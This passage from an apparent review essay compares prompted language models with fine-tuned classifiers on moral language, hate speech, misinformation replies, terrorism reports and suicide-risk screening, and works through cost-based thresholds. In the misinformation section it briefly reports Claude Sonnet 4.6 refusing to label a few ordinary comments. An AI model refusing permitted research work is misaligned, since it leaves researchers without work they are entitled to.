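CHARM's performance depended heavily on the mix of training texts. Trained without MFTCXplain, it fell behind Mformer on the debate arguments (0.82 against 0.86) and only matched it on the chatbot rules. Trained without the Reddit corpus, its AUC on the four new English datasets was between 0.53 and 0.59, barely better than guessing. Its AUC on Twitter also fell, from 0.87 to 0.66, even though the Twitter texts were still in the training data. The Twitter drop is hard to explain and suggests that the training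 is fragile.

Fu and Rizoiu then used CHARM to study tweets about COVID-19. To check it on this material, three annotators labelled 100 of the tweets without seeing CHARM's predictions, and its average AUC against their majority labels was 0.84. The check took little work and is well worth copying, but 100 tweets are too few to assess the rarer labels, such as the virtue of fairness, which the majority assigned to only two tweets.

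### Which tool suits unfamiliar text?

Small encoders lose most of their lead on kinds of text they were not trained on. On the corpus it had not seen in training, DeBERTa was about as good as the Claude Sonnet models of 2025 at telling posts apart. Mformer did worse on most new datasets than prompted GPT-4o-mini, which was a cheap model even when OpenAI released it in 2024. Someone without labelled texts therefore has little reason to expect better accuracy from an encoder trained on other people's data than from a good general model.

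Fine-tuned language models keep more of their lead. CHARM and the GPT-4o-mini version trained on 30,000 texts both usually beat Mformer on new text, and neither was far behind prompting except on the vignettes. On the familiar Twitter, Reddit and news texts, CHARM was far ahead of the prompted model. A fine-tuned language model may be the best choice for a project that mixes familiar and unfamiliar material, provided someone checks it on the unfamiliar part.

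Skórski and Landowska's advice to prioritise specialised models thus holds up best for users who can train on their own kind of text.

Cost is a weaker argument against prompting than Fu and Rizoiu's estimate suggests. They put the cost of prompting GPT-4o-mini at about $0.065 per thousand input tokens, based on a table by Chen and colleagues. But Chen and colleagues also list OpenAI's price, which works out to $0.00015 per thousand tokens. The higher figure is almost certainly the cost of a thousand texts, not a thousand tokens.

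### Moral language outside English

Almost all labelled moral text is in English, and no Slavic language had a labelled moral corpus, so Skórski tested whether translated English text could be used to train Polish classifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated about 50,000 of the tweets and Reddit comments for roughly $200, with instructions to keep the slang, swearing and sarcasm. Classifiers trained and tested on the translations typically had AUCs within 0.01 to 0.02 of those for the English originals.

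So the signs of moral language that a classifier relies on mostly survive translation. But the Polish texts are translations of American and French arguments, and annotators labelled the English versions. The study therefore can't show how well such a classifier would handle posts written by Polish people, which might appeal to loyalty or sanctity in ways that the American student annotators never labelled. It also didn't test a prompted model on Polish.

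Translation may lose more meaning in other languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) translated the eMFD word list into five languages and then back into English as a check. The average similarity score was 0.81 for Hindi and 0.68 for Arabic.

The Brazilian Instagram comments are a better test because Brazilians wrote them in Portuguese. Mformer, whose training texts were in English, had an AUC of only 0.62. Prompted GPT-4o-mini reached 0.78 without any labelled examples, and CHARM reached 0.82. When Fu and Rizoiu left MFTCXplain out of the training, CHARM's AUC on these comments dropped to 0.69, well below the prompted model's. MFTCXplain's few thousand labelled tweets, only some of them in Portuguese, seem to account for CHARM's lead. Some researchers worked on both MFTCXplain and the Brazilian dataset, so CHARM may have learned their way of labelling as well as the language.

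## Do the findings hold for hate speech and misinformation?

Most platforms have more reason to look for hate speech than for appeals to loyalty or sanctity, and researchers have labelled much more of it. Hate speech is therefore a good check on Skórski and Landowska's claim that general models miss more than specialised classifiers do. A check is useful because the moral corpora could be unusual and the general models in *The Moral Gap* are now old.

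### One model trained on 36 datasets

In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) pooled 36 English hate speech datasets, with about 650,000 training examples, and used them to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a general language model. They named the result HIPPO. They turned every example into a question with a short answer, such as whether the text should count as hateful ("yes" or "no"), so that one model could learn dozens of labelling schemes.

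They tested HIPPO on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. Most of the scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Average over 17 tasks | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| HIPPO | 70.3 |
| Best published system for each task | 68.5 |
| A separate fine-tuned model for each dataset | 68.0 |
| HIPPO without the tested dataset's training examples | 56.4 |
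| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 55.3 |
| HIPPO's base model, prompted | 50.4 |

HIPPO scored 15 points higher than GPT-5 mini, a small general model that OpenAI released in August 2025, but it had trained on examples from every dataset in the test. When Edman and colleagues retrained it nine times, leaving out a different test dataset each time, its average fell to 56.4. That was still 6 points better than prompting the same base model, so training on labels from other hate speech datasets did help. The retrained HIPPO was about even with GPT-5 mini, which did better on nine of the 17 tasks. DeBERTa's lead over the Claude Sonnet models shrank similarly on a moral corpus it hadn't trained on.

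The gap between HIPPO and GPT-5 mini is also much wider on tasks that use a dataset's own categories than on tasks that only require deciding whether a text is hateful or offensive. On the five tasks of the simpler kind, HIPPO averaged 78.2 and GPT-5 mini 74.6. At sorting sexist posts by type, HIPPO scored 71.2 and GPT-5 mini 41.9. At separating hateful, offensive and normal posts, they scored 69.5 and 40.8. Claude Sonnet 4 was similarly much better at detecting moral language than at classifying it.

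GPT-5 mini beat HIPPO on three tasks: deciding whether tweets in the HatEval19 dataset are hateful (66.8 against 56.8), and deciding whether abuse has a target in HASOC19 (58.0 against 52.8) and OffensEval20 (67.1 against 66.2). HIPPO's base model, before fine-tuning, also beat it on all three, so the training made it worse at them. For the two tasks about targets, a likely reason is that "targeted" is defined differently across the datasets. The label covers 51% of the relevant training examples in HatEval19, 85% in HASOC19 and 88% in OffensEval20, and Edman and colleagues suspect that the annotation guidelines differed.

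They also warn that their prompts were not optimised and contained no definitions or annotation guidelines, which many of the datasets don't make available. GPT-5 mini therefore had to infer what each dataset's categories covered. Its score of 55.3 is a reasonable estimate of what someone would get with a quick prompt, but someone who has the guidelines may get a higher score.

Training HIPPO in English made it worse than its base model at classifying hate speech in other languages. Edman and colleagues also ran it on HateCheck, a collection of short cases that test particular abilities, such as recognising a threat. It did worst in Arabic and Hindi. It still recognised harmless text almost perfectly, so its errors were mostly hate speech it missed. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset classified about as well as the base model and usually beat it on HateCheck.

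### Do definitions help the general model?

The missing definitions may matter less than one would hope. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested definitions as part of a study of structured decision models, which take a text, a question and a fixed list of answers, and return a score for each answer. Users can write the criteria in plain language, as with a prompted model, and can still adjust a threshold.

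They ran six decision models without any training on the task, alongside two general models from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. All eight labelled the same four sets of English texts. Dynamic contains texts that annotators wrote to fool hate speech classifiers, MHS contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab. The fourth set was HateCheck.

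| Macro F1 | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897 | 0.682 | 0.776 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.858 | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.974 |
| Jev, the best decision model on three of the four | 0.826 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.960 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned on the same dataset | 0.80 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.80–0.82 | – |

DistilBERT is a small encoder that was old by 2026. GPT-6 Sol easily beat it on the texts that people had written to fool classifiers. But DistilBERT was ahead by more than 0.1 on the MHS comments, the most ordinary of the four sets, and slightly ahead on HateXplain.

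DistilBERT usually did very badly on datasets it wasn't trained on. After training on MHS, it scored 0.429 on Dynamic and 0.273 on HateCheck, and after training on HateXplain it did little better. The version trained on Dynamic, however, scored 0.845 on HateCheck, perhaps because people wrote the texts in both sets to test classifiers. A DistilBERT model chosen for its score on MHS would have been nearly useless on Dynamic's texts.

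The results on definitions come from the six decision models and CoPE, a model trained to apply written policies. Adding a dataset's definition changed up to 28% of a model's answers, but agreement with the annotators clearly improved in only eight of 28 comparisons. It clearly worsened in another eight and didn't clearly change in the other 12. Even CoPE agreed less with the annotators on three of the four datasets with the definition added.

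Splitting a definition into separate questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, helped in 6 of 30 comparisons and hurt in 11. It helped neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor GPT-6 Sol.

The definitions were short paraphrases, though, and the one for HateXplain came from a different dataset because HateXplain's own instructions are unpublished. The Reddit annotators had a full coding manual with rulings on particular cases, which a short definition can't replace. The experiment is good evidence that a paragraph of definition won't reliably fix a prompt, but much weaker evidence about whether a full manual would.

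Moving the threshold was often more useful. Paschalides and colleagues used 200 labelled texts to choose a new threshold for Laya, one of the decision models, and its macro F1 on HateXplain rose from 0.733 to 0.795. On Dynamic, the same procedure did not improve Laya's score, but it raised another model's from 0.674 to 0.718.

The general models' errors on HateXplain are the reverse of what *The Moral Gap* would lead us to expect. GPT-5.6 Luna missed only 6% of the hateful posts but wrongly flagged about 44% of the non-hateful ones, and only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. GPT-6 Sol was more balanced, missing 22% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagging about 20% of the non-hateful ones. Many of the errors came from posts that annotators had called offensive but not hateful. In a three-way test, GPT-6 Sol labelled 42% of these as hate. A simple classifier based on counts of words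 and letter sequences, trained on 5,000 of the posts, scored higher than GPT-6 Sol on that test (0.639 against 0.604).

### Two tests with few missed cases

General models looked better when compared against real moderators' decisions. For *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderators' labels. They took at least 520 posts for each of three labels (rude, intolerant and threat) and added a random sample of posts that moderators had not labelled. Each model received a post and Bluesky's one-sentence description of the label, and answered yes or no.

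Four of the models were proprietary: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The other three were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

| | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 3%–19% | 0%–9% |
| Proprietary models | 2%–28% | 1%–7% |

The models missed only 2% to 5% of rude posts but wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of posts that were not rude. For intolerance and threats, they wrongly flagged almost no posts, but all except GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b missed substantially more.

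These rates are far better than those for moral foundations or HateXplain, partly because the test was easier. Chou and colleagues calculated them only on posts that the human reviewers agreed on, which leaves out the borderline cases. On all the posts in the rudeness test, the models matched Bluesky's moderators 84% to 91% of the time, about as often as the human reviewers matched one another.

A content filter also affected the results for three of the proprietary models. Microsoft's Azure service, which hosts them, blocks prompts that its filter classifies as harmful, and the researchers counted each blocked post as a "yes" from the model, whether or not that was the correct answer. In the threat test, the filter blocked 324 of the posts meant for GPT-4o, so a good part of GPT-4o's apparent skill at spotting threats may come from the filter.

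Low error rates can also mislead when violations are this rare. Moderators had labelled 33 of the 4.3 million text posts in the researchers' main sample as threats. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of the posts would raise about 43,000 false alarms. Moderators don't see every post, so there were probably more than 33 threats, but most of the tool's flags would still be wrong unless there were far more.

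Chou and colleagues didn't test a specialised classifier, but HateBench allows a comparison between a language model and several of them. It is a collection of texts about 34 identity groups, generated by language models and labelled by people. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) ran nine hate speech detectors on it. They also needed a tool to label new texts, so they checked how well GPT-5 mini agreed with the original human labels. The false alarm rates below are calculated from their reported precision, recall and counts.

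| On HateBench's original texts | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 8% | 18% | 0.865 |
| TweetHate | 18% | 11% | 0.844 |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 15% | 16% | 0.838 |
| Google's Perspective | 13% | 23% | 0.819 |

GPT-5 mini missed half as much hate as TweetHate, the best of the detectors, but raised more false alarms. The two distinguished hateful texts from the rest about equally well, with d′ values of about 2.3 and 2.2. So a prompted general model was at least as good here as the best off-the-shelf detector, even though Becker and colleagues chose the detectors' thresholds to maximize F1 on the test texts.

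The detectors did worse on human-written comments. TweetHate's F1 fell to 0.663 and Perspective's to 0.484. That test didn't include GPT-5 mini, so its score might have dropped as well.

Becker and colleagues also generated a new set of texts. Nearly all the detectors raised far too many false alarms on those about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 of these texts as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including ones like "Gay people are awesome". The problem did not appear in the original study's results, and Becker and colleagues blame the thresholds they had chosen. A threshold that gives the best overall F1 can evidently fail badly for one group. GPT-5 mini supplied most of the labels for the new texts, so they can't be used to compare GPT-5 mini with the detectors.

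### Replies to false claims

Misinformation researchers often study how people respond to a false claim. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) used 900 Reddit comments about three claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false. The claims were that a billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California, that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach, and that a deported man's knuckle tattoos proved he belonged to a gang. Two annotators sorted the comments into belief in the claim, fact-checks and everything else.

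The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa and DistilBERT on four fifths of the comments and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set. Seven other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the comments without any training on them.

| F1 | Belief | Fact-check | Other | Average (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
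| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, zero-shot | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, zero-shot | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Lee and colleagues attribute Sonnet's poor score on belief to its safety training, which they think makes it reluctant to say that a comment "spreads misinformation". They point out that it refused to label some comments. But it refused in only five of 900 calls, and an earlier Claude model supplied the answers for those five, so refusals can't explain the result.

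The wording of the labels is a better explanation. The models had to choose between "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". The annotators used "belief" much more broadly, to include anger at billionaires and calls to action for the California claim, and ridicule and political jokes for the bleach claim. A reader who knew only the phrase "spreads misinformation" would probably not apply it to a joke about Trump and bleach.

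Lee and colleagues also tried more specific labels, such as "outrage" and "endorse" for the California comments, and converted the answers back to the three categories. Sonnet's macro F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.65 on that topic, from 0.46 to 0.52 on bleach and from 0.41 to 0.54 on the tattoos. This raised its average across topics to 0.57 and closed about three quarters of the gap with RoBERTa, which averaged 0.62. Sonnet also beat DistilBERT on the California comments, although Lee and colleagues say that fine-tuning outperformed every zero-shot configuration.

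The researchers found those labels by reading the annotated comments, which a user with no labelled data couldn't do. Specific labels also didn't help every model. Haiku did slightly better with them on the California comments but worse on the other two topics. Still, the result fits the idea that a strong general model can follow annotators' conventions if someone tells it what they are.

### Reports of political violence

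In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (March 2026), Meher reached a similar conclusion in favour of fine-tuning. The task was to sort short descriptions of terrorist attacks into nine types, such as bombing, kidnapping and hijacking. Meher used 2,000 newer attacks to compare prompted general models with three models fine-tuned on about 170,000 earlier ones.

| | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
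| ConfliBERT, fine-tuned | 79.7% | 0.708 |
| Confli-mBERT, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.580 |
| ConflLlama, fine-tuned | 72.9% | 0.610 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, zero-shot | 65.9% | 0.602 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, zero-shot | 61.0% | 0.526 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, zero-shot | 56.5% | 0.492 |

ConfliBERT's developers had already trained it on writing about conflict, while Confli-mBERT began as an ordinary encoder. Every fine-tuned model was more accurate than every zero-shot model, but Gemini 3 Flash had a higher macro F1 than Confli-mBERT, which did poorly on the rare attack types. Meher's statement that no zero-shot model matched any fine-tuned one is therefore true of accuracy but not of macro F1.

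Much of the remaining gap comes from one category, "Unknown", which the database uses for attacks whose type the coders couldn't determine. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.07 on it, and ConfliBERT had 0.65. Without that category, ConfliBERT's lead over Gemini in macro F1 shrinks from about 0.11 to 0.05. Gemini couldn't infer from the word "Unknown" how uncertain the coders had to be before they used it. On bombings, which are easy to recognise from a description, Gemini matched the fine-tuned models with an F1 of 0.95.

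### Where prompting matches fine-tuning

Prompting also does well when a label means roughly what an ordinary reader would expect. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared nine prompted models with fine-tuned encoders in Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian, Macedonian and English. One task was to label sentences from parliamentary speeches as positive, negative or neutral. Most of the prompted models equalled or beat the encoder for this task, even though it was trained on 13,000 labelled sentences. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small DeepSeek model were consistently worse.

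The encoders beat most of the prompted models at identifying the topic of a speech or news article and the genre of a web page. Those tasks had between 8 and 22 labels, with guidelines for deciding, for example, whether a speech belongs under "Government Operations". Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues' explanation is that sentiment is a broad enough idea for a strong model to apply from a brief description, while topics and genres depend on the rules of a particular scheme. Their genre result for the South Slavic languages calls for some caution, because they had removed the more difficult texts from those test sets.

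This explanation also fits most of the results on hate speech, misinformation and political violence. The labels "offensive" and "bombing" have close to their everyday meanings, and general models came near the fine-tuned ones on both. The general models did badly on "belief" as Lee and colleagues' annotators used it, on "Unknown", and on the types of sexism in Edman and colleagues' tests. The moral foundations belong with these harder labels, because annotators applied them by the rules of a coding manual.

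Even on MHS, which asks plainly whether a comment contains hate speech, GPT-6 Sol did much worse than a classifier trained on similar comments. People use the familiar term "hate speech" confidently without agreeing on where offensive language ends and hate begins.

General models have a clearer advantage in smaller languages. In Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues' tests, most of these models scored 2 to 10 points lower on parliamentary speeches in South Slavic languages than on English ones. HIPPO's full training in English, by contrast, made its base model worse at finding hate speech in other languages. The encoders are faster. The one that sorted speeches by topic needed 0.02 seconds per speech, while GPT-5 needed 5.5. Users without human labels can get some of that speed by having a general model label training data for a small classifier, but the classifier will also learn the general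 model's mistakes.

### Do larger and newer models close the gap?

Larger models do better, up to a point. Edman and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on the same data. The 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 29.4, partly because it often failed to answer "yes" or "no" when asked to. The 4-billion version reached 70.3, and the 32-billion version only 71.7.

Among prompted models, size is a poor guide to performance. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored only slightly higher than the 8-billion version on replies to misinformation (0.47 against 0.42). The larger model was better at recognising fact-checks but worse at recognising belief. DeepSeek V3.2, with an estimated 685 billion parameters, did worse on terrorist attacks than Gemini 3 Flash, which Meher thinks is smaller. The small open-weight models did about as well as the proprietary ones on Bluesky posts.

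A model's size and capability can be poor guides to how well it will do. Sonnet, the more capable model, did worse than Haiku when the labels were vague, but it was the best of the seven zero-shot models on all three topics when the labels were specific. A stronger model may follow an instruction more exactly, which only helps if the instruction describes what the annotators did.

Models have improved a lot since 2023, but not steadily. In Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked second from last on average, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the top two places. GPT-5 came out more than a year after GPT-4o but ranked only slightly higher, with an average rank of 2.29 compared with 2.36.

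GPT-6 Sol is the newest general model in any of these comparisons, and its results are mixed. Paschalides and colleagues tested it with its reasoning switched off, so it might do better with reasoning on. It beat GPT-5.6 Luna by 0.10 on HateXplain and by 0.04 on Dynamic, but scored slightly lower than Luna on MHS. Decider, a decision model with only 2 billion parameters and no training on MHS, beat both by more than 0.1 there.

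## When is a missed case worse than a false alarm?

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged too many posts on HateXplain, while Claude Sonnet 4 missed more than half of the appeals to loyalty on Reddit. Which error is worse depends on how each affects people.

### Setting a threshold from two costs

Suppose a text has a probability p of being a threat. Let C_FN be the cost of missing a threat and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. If a platform flags the text, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

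(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the platform should flag every text with a probability above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives the reverse example, in which a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss and the threshold is 80%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the platform doesn't have to measure how bad either error is on its own.

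Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that under this rule it can be right to act as if something were true when it probably isn't. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan's full version of the rule also includes the consequences of correct decisions, so C_FN is the extra harm of missing a case compared with catching it. That extra harm is small if nobody can do anything about the cases a tool catches.

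The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the texts a tool scores at 0.8 should be positive. Wu and Resnick warn in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) that users can't assume this, since neural networks tend to be overconfident. When the scores rank texts well but aren't calibrated, Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) does much the same with a language model's probabilities, choosing the threshold that meets a target for precision, recall or cost.

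Probabilities that were right for one collection of texts will be wrong for another with a different prevalence. If nothing else has changed, we can correct them by multiplying the odds by the new prevalence odds and dividing by the old ones. Suppose a classifier trained on the Reddit corpus, where 11% of comments appeal to loyalty, gives a comment a 50% chance. If only 1% of the user's own texts appeal to loyalty, the odds become

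1 × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ÷ (0.11 ÷ 0.89) ≈ 0.08

which is a probability of about 8%. With a threshold of 10%, the user should no longer flag it.

A user who prompts a model to answer only yes or no doesn't choose the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which two older models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, flagged too little text as abusive, while Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 flagged too much. Each model erred in the same direction across datasets and prompts.

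### Choosing between two tools

The expected cost of using a tool, per text, is

prevalence × miss rate × C_FN + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate × C_FP

Skórski and Landowska's figures for loyalty on Reddit show how this works. Sonnet 4 missed 53.5% of the appeals and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the other comments, while DeBERTa missed 20.2% and wrongly flagged 19.4%. The two tools cost the same when

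C_FN ÷ C_FP = (0.194 − 0.100) ÷ (0.535 − 0.202) × (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence

| Per 1,000 texts | Missed: Sonnet 4 | Missed: DeBERTa | False alarms: Sonnet 4 | False alarms: DeBERTa | DeBERTa is cheaper if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% prevalence | 54 | 20 | 90 | 175 | about 2.5 false alarms |
| 1% prevalence | 5 | 2 | 99 | 192 | about 28 false alarms |

At 1% prevalence, DeBERTa finds about three more appeals to loyalty than Sonnet 4 but raises 93 more false alarms. It may be better to use neither model. Sonnet 4 is worth running at that prevalence only if a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm, and DeBERTa only if it is more than about 24 times as bad.

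These figures illustrate the method and shouldn't be used to choose a tool. At its other threshold, DeBERTa missed 36.1% and wrongly flagged about 9%, which beats Sonnet 4 on both errors, however they are weighted. Someone with that classifier would therefore be choosing between its two thresholds. The lower one is better if a miss is more than about 6 times as bad as a false alarm at 10% prevalence, or about 65 times as bad at 1%.

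When trained on tweets instead, DeBERTa missed 35.7% of the loyalty comments and wrongly flagged 24.3% of the others. At 10% prevalence, its errors would do less total harm than Sonnet 4's only if a miss were more than about 7 times as harmful as a false alarm. At 1% prevalence, a miss would have to be more than about 80 times as harmful.

### Screening for suicide risk

Missing a message from someone planning suicide could lead to a death, while a false alarm may take only a few minutes of a counsellor's time. It therefore seems reasonable to treat a missed case as hundreds of times worse than a false alarm, which would mean flagging messages even when the probability that the writer is planning suicide is below 1%. But such messages are so rare in everyday writing that even a very accurate tool raises many false alarms.

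Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, tested this on what teenagers typed on their own phones. Trained raters had labelled 171,468 entries, such as messages and web searches, and found 749 (0.44%) to be suicide-related. The researchers compared a word list with GPT-4o mini, which they prompted with a few examples. The false alarm rates below are calculated from their published figures.

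| | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list for teenagers | 14% | 0.3% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14% | 0.7% | 36% |

Both tools missed about 105 entries. The word list raised roughly 490 false alarms and GPT-4o mini roughly 1,150, so GPT-4o mini was the worse choice no matter how missed cases are weighted against false alarms. The researchers had adapted the word list to teenagers' slang using other entries from the same kind of source, but they had not adapted GPT-4o mini in this way. They caution that a newer or fine-tuned model might do better.

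In a younger group at lower risk, only 34 of 54,221 entries were suicide-related. The word list's F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.40, probably because false alarms made up a larger share of its flags.

Even a correct flag often didn't indicate danger. Staff read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in one group of teenagers and judged 53% of them to be suicide-related. An estimated 20% of those were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms" (short for "kill myself"). Only about 14.5% of the suicide-related entries, or roughly one in 13 of all flagged entries, expressed the writer's own genuine and current thoughts of suicide or suicidal behaviour. If every flag led to a call to the parents, most calls would be about other kinds of entries.

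The other flags may still be useful, since someone who is joking may also be struggling. Bloom and colleagues stress that nobody knows which kinds of suicide-related language, if any, predict an attempt in the near future. So we can't work out C_FN by counting the lives lost per missed message.

Whether a missed case is worse than a false alarm also depends on how quickly someone responds to a flag. Suicide-related entries were most common between midnight and 6 a.m., when few support services are available. If a school's staff read the flags only the next morning, flagging a message at 2 a.m. may do little more good than missing it. In that case, hiring someone to read flags overnight could help more than a better classifier.

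People at risk are even harder to identify when they may not mention suicide. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, the best zero-shot model assessed suicide risk from patients' narratives about themselves with an AUC of 0.731. Adding examples to the prompt barely changed this model's result. If the scores for people at risk and for everyone else follow bell curves of equal width, catching 86% of the people at risk would mean wrongly flagging about 58% of everyone else.

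### Grooming and removing posts

In grooming, an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them. A missed case can leave the child with the abuser, but a false alarm can make an innocent relative or teacher a suspect. The right threshold for flagging a conversation depends on what happens after it is flagged. If a trained person first reads the conversation in confidence, a false alarm does limited harm and a low threshold makes sense. Reporting someone to the police should require much stronger evidence.

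Removing posts also calls for more than one threshold. Leaving up an insult is usually less serious than leaving up a threat, and hiding a post for an hour does less harm than closing an account. The delivery company DoorDash varies its response by severity when it screens chats between customers and couriers. In *SafeChat*, a 2026 conference talk, DoorDash engineer Pereira explains that a language model scores suspicious messages for qualities such as profanity and threat. The company censors a swear word but delivers the rest of the message. It blocks insults and threats entirely, and lets the recipient of a threat cancel the order at no cost. Pereira advises asking the model for a score rather than a yes or no, because the threshold on a score can be adjusted.

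### Can these harms go on one scale?

The strongest objection to the cost rule is that a false alarm can wrong the person flagged, and helping someone else may not make up for that. A teenager whose private joke reaches a school counsellor may feel ashamed or watched. For many young people, telling a friend about their distress is a way of getting help, and Bloom and colleagues warn that surveillance could discourage them from doing so. Teenagers already write "sewerslide" instead of "suicide" to avoid filters, and they may move to apps that nobody monitors.

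Such reactions also make the calculation less reliable, because the rule treats each text separately, while a false alarm today can make a genuine case harder to find next month. The total harm also doesn't show who is affected. Five hundred false alarms about gay people add up to the same total as 500 spread over everyone, but they are less fair. The word list, for example, flagged more language from girls and from sexual and gender minorities, and Bloom and colleagues can't yet say whether this reflects a real difference or bias.

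Defenders of the rule can reply that every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, whether or not anyone states it. A helpline that flags messages at a probability of 2% is acting as if a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Stating that number is better because people can then argue about it. I think this reply is right, but stating a ratio doesn't justify it to the people affected by the false alarms.

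A more defensible method is to set limits first. A platform could require that no group's false alarm rate exceed 1%, then catch as many threats as it can within that limit. This avoids assigning a numerical weight to every harm, though someone still has to justify the 1% figure. Neither method is enough to decide whether the platform should monitor private messages at all, since monitoring also intrudes on people the tool never flags.

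### Measuring moral language across a corpus

A researcher who measures how often tweets appeal to loyalty doesn't act on any single tweet. Misses and false alarms can then cancel out, but in the example of the #MeToo and Baltimore tweets they didn't. The share of texts that a tool flags is

flagged share = true share × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Given its error rates for loyalty in Reddit texts, Sonnet 4 would flag the right number only if about 16% of the texts appealed to loyalty. It would undercount if more did and overcount if fewer did, and the overcount is severe for rare labels.

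| True share | Flagged by Sonnet 4 | Flagged by DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 13.7% | 25.4% |

If appeals to loyalty became ten times as common, the flagged share would rise by only about 30%.

We can solve the equation for the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

For DeBERTa's 25.4%, the formula gives (0.254 − 0.194) ÷ (1 − 0.202 − 0.194), or about 10%, which is the correct figure. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers.

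*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The denominator is 0.604 for DeBERTa and 0.365 for Sonnet 4. If the true share is 1% and the researcher's figure for the false positive rate is off by one percentage point, the estimated share will be off by about 1.6 points with DeBERTa and 2.7 with Sonnet 4, both more than the true share itself.

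For very rare content, the false positive rate matters most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of the detected violations are false. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimize false positives while keeping recall above a set level. The labels don't trigger any action against users, so a false positive distorts the estimate but doesn't get anyone's post removed.

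*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police reports of car crashes for cases of pregnancy and fetal harm. Only about one in 1,000 reports contained a case, so a corrected count for the whole collection would have been meaningless. The study instead applied the correction only to reports that an initial stage had picked out, 78% of which were real cases. The correction is stable at that higher rate, but it can't recover cases that the initial stage missed.

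### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that the tool's error rates are the same on the new texts as on the texts used to measure them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, then used them to correct results for 65,704 pairs.

Suppose a researcher corrects DeBERTa's counts with its familiar Reddit rates, but on the new texts it actually misses 35.7% of the appeals and wrongly flags 24.3% of the rest. These are the rates for the version trained on tweets, so a change of this size is realistic. If 1% of the new texts appeal to loyalty, DeBERTa flags 24.7% of them, and the "corrected" share is

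(0.247 − 0.194) ÷ 0.604 ≈ 8.8%

The estimate is almost nine times too high. If the false positive rate had fallen instead, the formula could have given a negative share.

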